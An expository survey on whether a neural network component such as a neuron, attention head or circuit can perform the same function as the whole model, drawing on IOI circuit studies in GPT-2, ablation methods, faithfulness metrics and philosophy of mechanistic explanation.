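# Whether a component of a neural network can perform the same function as the whole model

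## What a network's parts are, and what "the same function" can mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs, usually by taking the network apart and studying the parts. Papers in the field often report that a small part, perhaps one neuron or a few dozen attention heads, does the same thing as the whole network on some task. The meaning of that claim depends on what the researchers count as a part and what they count as doing the same thing.

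Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers can compare new results on it with many earlier ones. For example, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives its main results on GPT-2 because GPT-2 is the only model that all the earlier circuit-search methods support.

### A transformer as a graph

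GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position. Twelve layers follow, each with 12 attention heads and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Every head and every MLP takes the running total as input and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as just the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, with no processing of its own.

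Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three vectors from the running total at each position: a query, a key and a value. When the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the head adds a transformed version of the earlier position's value to the later position's total. An MLP processes each position separately, using neurons that each output a single number. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

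Since each component only adds to the total, the final state of the stream is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head outputs}) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP outputs})$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. This lets researchers draw the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component passes information to another. An output stays in the sum once a component has added it, so a head in layer 2 has an edge to a head in layer 9 as well as to its neighbours in layer 3. If one counts the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, GPT-2 small has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. That makes 32,491, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, round to 32,000.

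A component is any part of a network that a researcher singles out for study, at any scale. The same network can be divided into 12 layers, into 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, or into tens of thousands of neurons. It can also be divided into learned features, which are directions in the space of activations that researchers extract with another algorithm. An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input. None of these divisions is obviously the right one. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that attention heads do too. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention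 for the purpose at hand.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that its discoverers say carries out some task. The rest of the network is the circuit's complement.

### The IOI task, ablation and patching

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model receives a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name. The right name's probability averaged 49%, with the rest spread over the other tokens in the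 vocabulary.

Researchers test which components matter here by interfering with them while the model runs. One method is ablation, which overwrites a component's activation to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its value on one other prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation. They took means over prompts with three unrelated names ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to"). This mean preserves what the prompts share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies, such as which name has occurred twice.

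Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of saving an activation while the model runs on "the capital of Italy is", then substituting it when the model runs on "the capital of France is". If the output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information about which country is in question. The experiment does not detect components that encode what both prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Patching and resample ablation are mechanically the same operation, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably. The word "ablation" suggests deleting a signal, while "patching" covers any replacement, including one that restores a signal.

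Researchers test a circuit with the same tools. They usually leave it in place, run the whole model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and look at the logits. Faithfulness usually refers to how closely this partly disabled model matches the intact one.

### Three senses of "function"

A component has the same function as the whole, in the input-output sense, if both give the same outputs for the same inputs over a stated range of inputs. For example, a supermarket till and the adding unit inside it produce the same total from the same list of prices, so they have the same function over lists of prices. The range has to be stated because the till also prints receipts and opens a drawer. The network counterpart would be a set of attention heads that, with the other heads ablated, ranks "Mary" over "John" on the same prompts as the intact model.

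Suppose one till adds each price as it comes, while another groups identical items, multiplies, and then adds the subtotals. They always give the same total but take different intermediate steps, so they differ in the algorithm sense. IOI has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues describe the task by a rule, which is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They think their circuit of 26 heads implements a procedure that lists the names so far, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. The rule and the procedure always agree on IOI prompts. They differ on "When Mary and John went to Mary's shop, John gave a drink to", because removing repeated names leaves nothing, while the rule still gives "Mary". As Williams and colleagues point out, a model's success at some input-output function does not show how the model carries it out.

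The till's barcode scanner supplies prices but does not add them up. Supplying prices is its function in the role sense, meaning what a part contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it. Philosophers of science talk about mechanisms in a similar way. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organization. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues describe "Duplicate Token Heads", which write to the stream a signal that a name has already occurred. These heads have a role in IOI, but they do not output the answer.

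These senses are easy to confuse. "This head does indirect object identification" may mean only that the head plays some role in the task, which is a far weaker claim than that the head could stand in for the model. An input-output match is necessary for two things to run the same algorithm, but does not establish that they do. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) make this point about faithfulness scores in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, calling them a "crude surrogate" for the algorithmic match that researchers want. They see no agreed way yet to measure the algorithmic match itself.

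### Outputs that cannot be compared directly

A neuron can't literally compute the same function as the whole model, because their outputs have different forms. In GPT-2 small, a neuron outputs one number, while the model outputs 50,257 logits. An attention head outputs a vector of 768 numbers, but that still isn't a distribution over tokens. A part's output therefore has to be converted before it can be compared with the model's.

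Wang and colleagues left the embedding, the unembedding and every MLP on while they ablated attention heads. They also found that the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. So "these heads perform IOI" is shorthand for saying that the heads perform it together with the parts left on.

The other candidate is a decoder that the researcher adds. The logit lens, described in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's own unembedding matrix, as though the model had no further layers. The tuned lens trains an extra transformation to go before that matrix. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the logit lens captures only an activation's direct effect on the output and misses what later components would have done with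 it. The tuned lens decodes more accurately but gives a less faithful picture of when the model has finished computing. Any trained decoder may also do some of the work itself, in which case a match with the whole model shows what the part and the decoder compute together.

Literal sameness is possible in principle. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a toy network with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes that each output one bit:

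- $v_1 = x_2$
- $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$
- $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$
- $v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the exclusive or of all six nodes. The equal pairs cancel and $v_6$ adds nothing, so the output is always $x_2$. The value of node $v_1$ therefore equals the network's output on every input, without a decoder.

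A language model differs from the toy in scope as well as in output format. It predicts text in general, and nobody expects a circuit for IOI to continue a recipe or a line of French as the full model would. Conmy and colleagues note that researchers have reverse-engineered some small models over their entire training distribution, but that this is intractable for language models, so researchers focus on one task at a time. A circuit can therefore match a language model at most on a chosen task. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain that choosing a task involves choosing a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each, and a measure of success. For IOI they also narrow the output, comparing only the logits of the two names in the prompt.

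### The claim in testable form

Put together, these choices turn "the part does what the whole does" into something an experiment can refute:

> With the complement ablated by method A, circuit C matches model M on input distribution D, by measure d, to within error e.

If $C_A(x)$ is the output on input $x$ when the complement is ablated by method A, one version of the claim is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,d\big(M(x),\, C_A(x)\big)\big] \le e$$

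which says that the mismatch is small on average. Hadad and colleagues work with a stricter version, in which the mismatch must stay within the tolerance for every input in a continuous region. A looser version compares the average output of the circuit with the average output of the model. Wang and colleagues' headline test is of this loose kind, and their claim fills in the terms as follows.

| Term | Value in the IOI claim |
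|---|---|
| C | 26 attention heads at stated token positions, with all MLPs left on |
| M | GPT-2 small |
| A | mean ablation, with averages over three-name prompts of the same template |
| D | IOI prompts from 15 templates |
| d | gap between the circuit's and the model's average logit difference |
| e | 13% of the model's average |

Drop any one of the terms and the claim changes.

Without C, the statement that some part of the model suffices is trivially true, because the whole network counts as a part and matches itself. C also has to be described in enough detail. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of components cannot distinguish two circuits that wire the same components differently, so it specifies circuits by their edges. M matters because a circuit is a set of locations in one trained network. The tenth head of layer 9 in GPT-2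 small has no automatic counterpart in another model, or even in a second training run of the same model.

The toy network shows what happens without A. Suppose the circuit is $v_1$ alone. If the other five nodes are set to 0, the output is $x_2$, which matches the whole network on every input. If they are set to 1, the output is the opposite of $x_2$ on every input. A reasonable objection is that setting all five to 1 is unfair, since $v_6$ is never 1 in normal operation. This is also the usual objection to zero ablation in real networks, where an all-zero activation may never occur. If the five nodes are instead held at the values they take together on any real input, they cancel and $v_1$ matches the network again.

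In transformers, the ablation method can even determine what the task is. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the edge out, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge. Similarly, in IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that make the model output a name at all, while one tested with mean ablation can omit them because the mean activations already carry that information. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". The strictest standard is a standalone circuit (called a "sheaf" in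 some papers), which still performs the task when everything outside it is set to zero.

The choice of ablation can also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng and colleagues made pairs of equally sized circuits for a task called Greater-Than, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. They measured how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out prompts. This happened in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, with the same circuits and held-out results.

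If D covers only inputs where $x_1 = x_2$, then $v_2$, which just copies $x_1$, also matches the whole toy network perfectly, but it is wrong on the other two inputs. Similarly, Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit that matches a language model on one prompt may compute a very different function overall. They also found that prompts from different templates for the same task activate different circuits, so even "on subject–verb agreement" can be too loose a description of D.

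The choice of the measure d determines whether a circuit is tested on matching the model or on getting the right answer. GPT-2 small is right on 99.3% of IOI prompts. A circuit that was always right would score higher than the model on accuracy and agree with it on 99.3% of prompts, yet reproduce none of its mistakes. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues score circuits against the model's own choice, right or wrong. Averaging can also hide mismatches. If the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 7 and 1, the averages agree, though the circuit is off by 3 both times. Comparing full output distributions does not reliably show whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues observe that a small shift can flip the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, while a much larger shift elsewhere may not change it.

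That leaves e. Without a tolerance, "matches" either means exact equality, which hardly any circuit in a trained language model would achieve, or means whatever the reader likes. A tolerance also needs a baseline, since on a choice between two names a coin gets half of them right. Zhang and colleagues build the baseline into the score:

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\varnothing}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\varnothing}$$

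Here $\bar m$ is the average margin by which the right answer exceeds the strongest alternative, computed for the circuit, the full model, and an empty circuit in which everything is ablated. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues removes an edge if doing so worsens the match by less than a set threshold, so a higher threshold tends to produce a smaller circuit.

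Even with every term specified, this is a claim only in the input-output sense. In the toy network, $v_1$ passes the test with zero error on all four inputs, and so does the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. The test cannot distinguish these two circuits, even though they share no nodes and $v_1$ copies a bit while the pair combines that bit with another and then recovers it.

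## Philosophical arguments about parts and wholes

Neuroscientists credited parts of the brain with the work of the whole long before anyone looked for circuits in language models, and philosophers of science have studied how those claims fared. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson did so in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, which Bechtel summarises in *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997). On their account, researchers explain a system by decomposition and localization. Decomposition means working out which smaller tasks the system's behaviour requires, and localization means finding the parts that carry them out.

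### From one component to several

Researchers often start by crediting a single component with the whole activity, which Bechtel and Richardson call direct localization. In 1861, for example, the surgeon Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex, because patients with damage there had trouble speaking. Many researchers concluded that he had located language in general. In 1874 Carl Wernicke separated several language tasks and placed them in different areas. This is complex localization, in which each component does one step and passes the result forward. Researchers often then discover feedback from later components to earlier ones. Bechtel and Richardson call the result an integrated system, in which each component still has its own task, but how it performs that task depends partly on the others.

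Bechtel sees direct localization as useful even when it proves wrong, because it gives researchers a simple claim to test, and the evidence that refutes the claim often shows them how to revise it.

Work on the IOI task involves both direct and complex localization. The claim that 26 heads do what GPT-2 small does is a direct localization, because it attributes the whole activity to one component, the circuit. Wang and colleagues then divided the heads into groups with different functions, such as detecting a repeated name, which is complex localization. A transformer has no brain-like feedback while it makes a single prediction, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

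### Why parts usually do something different

Bechtel's main example is the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computer program that would do the same job in separate operations, such as measuring the speed and calculating a correction. He thought only the program had parts with distinct tasks.

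Bechtel replies that the governor also has parts with distinct tasks. The valve controls the steam, and the arms convert the wheel's speed into an angle that the linkage can use. But these tasks don't correspond to the steps of the program, and a description of them ("the arms swing out") doesn't mention regulating speed, so connecting what the parts do with what the governor does takes an extra step. Bechtel argues that brain researchers should likewise find out what the brain's parts do, rather than assume that they follow the steps a person would list when analysing the task. Similarly, in a language model, the procedure of listing names and crossing out repeats may or may not describe what any attention head does.

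Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, built this difference between part and whole into a definition of function. In slightly simplified form:

A part of a system has the function of doing F if it can do F in that system and a correct explanation of how the system does G relies on that ability.

What a part does (F) normally differs from what the whole does (G). A heart pumps, and biologists use its pumping to explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen around the body. A worker on an assembly line completes one task, and the line produces the finished product. The role sense of "function" refers to functions of this kind, which philosophers call Cummins functions. Whether something counts as a Cummins function depends on what is being explained. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't a function of the heart in an account of circulation, because it plays no part in explaining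 how blood circulates.

A part can have an ability that is not its function. Cummins points out that something may be able to pump without ever serving as a pump. Likewise, a set of attention heads might rank "Mary" above "John" when researchers ablate everything else, yet not affect the ranking in the intact model, for instance because another component cancels the set's output.

A part can also have a function even if the system could do without that part. Cummins's left kidney removed waste from his blood, though his right kidney could have managed alone. He used this example against Ernest Nagel, who had analysed functions as necessary conditions. If scientists had at first known only about the left kidney, anything they said about its function would have been false on Nagel's analysis, because there was a second kidney they hadn't found. So an attention head may have a function even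 if the model works without it.

Cummins's definition allows a part's function to be the same as the ability of the whole that it helps explain, but he thinks describing functions becomes less useful as the two become more similar. He imagines someone explaining the total noise of the circulatory system by saying that each part makes its own noise and that the heartbeat makes the total throb. This is true but explains very little. He considers an analysis more interesting when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the organization of the parts has to account for the difference. By that standard, a component that did everything the network does on some task would explain little about how the network does it. Finding one would still be useful, since researchers could then ignore the rest of the network on that task and look for the explanation inside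 the component.

### Inner agents, and words such as "knows"

The philosophy of mind has an older version of this worry. Suppose someone explains how people see by saying that a little person in the head, a homunculus, watches the images coming in from the eyes. The homunculus must also be able to see, and explaining that takes another homunculus, and so on without end. The website Principia Cybernetica Web raises this objection to the idea of the mind as a control centre.

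Daniel Dennett argued that homunculi are harmless as long as each is less clever than the one it helps to explain. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he quotes an earlier version of this argument from his book *Brainstorms* (1978). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the job among evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then divides each of those into simpler units. The process ends with units that only need to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. By 2008 Dennett regretted describing the units as a committee, because he now thought that neurons compete for resources and influence, but he still thought the argument was basically right. Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, argues that Dennett's approach fails to get rid of the homunculus.

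GPT-2 small poses no risk of an infinite regress, because any circuit in it ultimately consists of simple arithmetic. But the objection does show why an explanation can't end with "the circuit does it". Millière and Buckner (2024) argue similarly, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, that even a complete mathematical description of a whole language model would not explain its behaviour in a specific context, because it only redescribes what the model does. To explain the behaviour, researchers have to intervene on particular parts and see what changes. Reporting only that 26 heads do what the model does would redescribe the behaviour on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving each group of heads a simpler job than IOI, as Dennett's answer requires.

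In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker describe what they call the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). This is the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only when said of the whole. They argue that a person sees, thinks and knows things but a brain does not, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They say these words are tied to behaviour, such as an animal leaping out of the way when it sees a predator, and a brain cannot leap. They make an exception for words like "hurts" and "itches", since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

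Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that it is reasonable to stretch the words to cover them. He argued that part of a brain can "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answered that the child can at least point to her father and answer questions about him, while no part of a brain can do anything similar. John Searle objected instead that a brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person. Bennett and Hacker responded that the brain is part of a human being in the same way as an arm or a leg.

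Bennett and Hacker disagree with Dennett about what justifies a new use of an old word. "Sort of believes" may be a useful extension of "believes" if a similar process is enough to justify it, but the phrase is meaningless if similar behaviour is required. Bennett and Hacker concede that people could agree to call a brain conscious whenever its owner is, but they don't see what anyone would gain.

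This dispute doesn't affect the claim that a circuit matches a model's outputs on IOI prompts. That claim compares the circuit's logits with the model's, which makes sense as long as the circuit's output goes through the unembedding. The mechanical examples don't rule out the claim either. A fusée can't keep time, but a clock's complete movement can, even outside its case, so whether a part shares an ability with the whole has to be tested.

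"The circuit knows that Mary got the drink" is a different kind of claim. Bennett and Hacker describe knowledge as a complex set of abilities, and the more complex an ability is, the more varied the evidence for it. An IOI circuit can favour one name at the end of a certain kind of sentence, but it may not help answer the question "Who has the drink?" Bennett and Hacker would reject the sentence even if it were about the whole model, because they deny that computers know or calculate anything. They call ascribing knowledge to a computer a mistake, but not a mereological one. Someone commits the mereological fallacy only if they think the model literally knows things and then ascribe that knowledge to one of its parts. The same reasoning applies to the claim that a circuit "decides" something.

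In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) think that language models can understand things, and they ascribe this understanding to the whole model. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", which is roughly internal structure that mirrors the relevant facts and uses them reliably. This circuitry can consist of several mechanisms that are sufficient only together. For example, when the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is about 92, and another computes that it ends in 5. The model needs both to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the one, so its abilities to add and to explain addition are not connected in the way that a person's usually are.

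Queloz and Beckmann also warn against a "localisation fallacy". A researcher commits it by finding that a model performs a task with a sound circuit, and then concluding that the model has no sound basis for its answers in cases where that circuit is inactive. Another circuit may produce those answers, and searches of GPT-2 have found several circuits that are each sufficient for the same task. It is the same mistake as thinking that a person without a left kidney can't clean their blood. Unlike the mereological fallacy, it doesn't depend on psychological words, so it is just as much of a risk with a circuit that only ranks names.

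### Parts that depend on what is outside them

Even when a part does something, the machinery for doing it may not all be inside the part. Anderson, writing about neuroscience, distinguishes the system that does something from the mechanism by which it does it. He finds three ways in which they can be related:

- **The mechanism is part of the system.** A car moves by means of its drive-train.
- **The mechanism and the system are identical.** Anderson can't think of an uncontroversial example and expects such cases to be rare.
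- **The mechanism and the system overlap.** A neuron fires, but the mechanism includes ions in the fluid outside it.

His most extreme case of overlap comes from the retina, where some cells respond only to movement in a particular direction. Such a cell shares at most one part, a synapse, with the mechanism that makes it selective.

An ordinary circuit claim resembles the case of the car, since the model performs indirect object identification (IOI) using something inside it. Claims about single heads more often involve overlap. A head may output the right name only because earlier heads, which are not part of it, supply the signals that direct its attention.

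One response, which Anderson attributes to Kohler, is to redraw the boundary so that the system includes everything in the mechanism. The system and the mechanism are then identical by definition. Anderson objects that this makes systems larger and vaguer, and that it creates identity "by legislation". Similarly, if a researcher keeps adding whatever a circuit needs, the circuit will match the model more closely, but the claim that a *part* of the model is enough will become less informative.

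Some philosophers go further and doubt that the functions of a brain always belong to particular parts. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that both localization and decomposition fail for some explanations in systems neuroscience. They take these two strategies to define mechanistic explanation, so philosophers must either stretch the idea of a mechanism or accept that some explanations in biology aren't mechanistic.

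Doubts about localizing mental functions in parts of the brain date back at least to the 1820s. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, describes experiments from that decade in which Pierre Flourens removed pieces of pigeons' brains. Within the cerebrum, the effect depended on how much he removed, and he found no special regions for perception or memory. In 1950 Karl Lashley held a similar view of the areas of the cortex not devoted to basic sensing or movement.

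Localization is easiest in what Herbert Simon called a nearly decomposable system. Simon's example is a building whose rooms are well but imperfectly insulated from each other. Over a short period, each room settles at its own temperature almost independently of the rest. Over a longer period, each room's temperature depends on the other rooms only through their average. Mean ablation relies on a similar condition. When researchers replace the activations in the rest of the network with their averages, a circuit will keep working, barring coincidence, only if it didn't depend on the details of those activations.

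Bechtel doesn't think brains are nearly decomposable, but he draws a milder conclusion than Silberstein and Chemero. In 1997 he noted that neuroscientists had identified 32 regions in the macaque's visual system and roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of those possible. Different regions still process colour, shape and movement. In later work he describes the brain as a small-world network, which has dense clusters of nearby units and enough long-range links to keep the path between any two units short. The clusters can specialise, while the long-range links allow the rest of the brain to influence them. A region therefore has its own operation, which can vary a good deal with what other regions are doing.

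If circuits are like this, then disabling the rest of the network to study a circuit may change what the circuit does. The wiring of GPT-2 small doesn't show whether they are like this, because every head connects to every head in later layers. Any separation into specialised parts has to come from the weights, which can make most of those connections negligible on a particular task.

### Whether a network has one right set of parts

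Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Besides decomposition and localization, they recommend recomposition, which means building the system back up from its parts. Their example comes from Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced a curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple filters combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into full curve detectors. To check that the neurons weren't just recognising certain curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that colour and fill made no difference. One of the team then built a version of the circuit by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner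 and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed.

The hand-built version matches only the curve circuit, whereas InceptionV1 classifies whole images. Kästner and Crook ultimately want to know how the entire network works, and curve detection is one part of that. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) applies their approach to design and suggests building in localization from the start, because the more an architecture supports it, the easier the architecture should be to interpret.

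Williams and colleagues doubt that a model has a single correct decomposition, which bears on the question of how many features it has. Many researchers extract features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of features. Depending on the autoencoder's settings, the same model yields fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. Anyone who expects a single true list of features would see this effect, called feature splitting, as a defect. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any one level as more real than the others. They draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different aim.

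Dewhurst and Isaac (2021) argue in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism* that levels may not nest the way muscle cells do inside a ventricle and a ventricle does inside a heart, even for a single phenomenon. Researchers decide which parts matter by attributing functions to them, and different functions can sort the parts into groups that overlap without one containing the other. Their example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect one another through electric fields. It contributes to neurons' firing but doesn't fit the hierarchy of parts that neuroscientists get by studying synapses.

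Other researchers still hope for a single answer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes methods that aim to divide a network's weights into components so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and ablating the unneeded ones in any combination does not harm the output. On this view, components that meet such conditions are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms.

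Requiring a circuit to work whichever of the other nodes are ablated is demanding, as the six-node toy network shows. Node $v_1$ alone matches the whole network if the other five nodes are all set to 0. But if only $v_2$ is set to 0, nothing cancels $v_3$, and the output becomes $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_1 = 1$. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ fails in a similar way. The smallest circuit that passes on every input is $v_1$ to $v_5$, and no other circuit of that size passes. So a strict enough test can single out one decomposition. A pluralist could reply that the choice of test still depends on the purpose, since someone who wanted a compact replacement for the network would be better off with $v_1$.

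Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept something from each side. They think that a network's internal computations amount to an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation", and that a researcher's explanation can match it more or less closely. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate steps match as well. Let $x_i$ be the model's activations at layer $i$, and $s_i$ the activations that the explanation gives for that layer. Explanatory faithfulness over a range of inputs then requires

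$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

This is one way to define "same function" precisely when it means running the same algorithm. In the toy network, $v_1$ gets every output right but accounts for only one of the six values inside the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that the best explanation depends on who wants it and what for. Someone who only wants to steer a model can accept less precision than someone who needs a guarantee of safety. The researcher's theory also matters, since using a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that one also has to choose a metric for precision. In a claim that a circuit matches a model, the scale is the tolerance e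 and the metric is the measure d. Two researchers with different purposes could therefore agree on every measurement of a circuit and still disagree about whether it does what the model does.

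## Evidence from observing single neurons, attention heads and layers

Before they searched for circuits, researchers studied networks one unit at a time, much as neuroscientists record from single cells. They assign a function to a unit mainly by looking at which inputs activate it, testing what they can decode from its activation, working out from its weights what it would do with a given input, or measuring its direct effect on the logits.

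The direct effect is easy to calculate in a transformer because the final state of the residual stream is a sum. Apart from a normalisation step, the unembedding turns each term of the sum into its own share of every logit. If a head's output is $h$, and $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the unembedding vectors for the two names, the head directly raises "Mary" over "John" by

$$h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

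*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used direct logit attribution to trace back through GPT-2 small from a neuron in layer 3 that responds to the phrase "not hesitate". The method leaves out a unit's effects through later components, so a unit that works mainly through them can score close to zero.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known case of a single neuron that seemed to do a whole network's job comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network, which reads text one byte at a time and keeps a running state of 4,096 numbers, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave it no labels showing which reviews were positive. They then ran the network on IMDB film reviews and fitted a simple classifier to its final state.

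The values of one unit fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. When they fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 during text generation, the network wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively.

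The "whole" in this comparison is a classifier fitted to all the units. The network itself predicts bytes, which the sentiment neuron can't do. The similar scores also don't show that the two classifiers make the same predictions. Given error rates of 7.70% and 7.12%, their predictions could differ on as few as 0.58% of the reviews or as many as 14.82%.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the information really was in one place. They trained new classifiers on all the neurons, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on everything except the sentiment neuron:

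| Reviews | All neurons | Sentiment neuron only | Sentiment neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose slightly on one data set. Most of 1,000 classifiers trained on random sets of 100 neurons also beat the sentiment neuron. So the neuron carried most of the information about sentiment, but so did many other groups of neurons. The running network still had the neuron, so the experiment shows where the information was available, but not which units the network relied on when it wrote reviews.

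More recently, researchers have usually looked for sentiment in a direction that runs across many neurons. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found that deleting one such direction throughout three language models made them worse at classifying sentiment, while deleting random directions of the same size did not. The paper doesn't claim that this direction is the only cause of the models' answers.

### Selective neurons

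The sentiment neuron attracted attention because it was selective, meaning that it responded very differently to different classes of input. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measured this in image classifiers with an index, given here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

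Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

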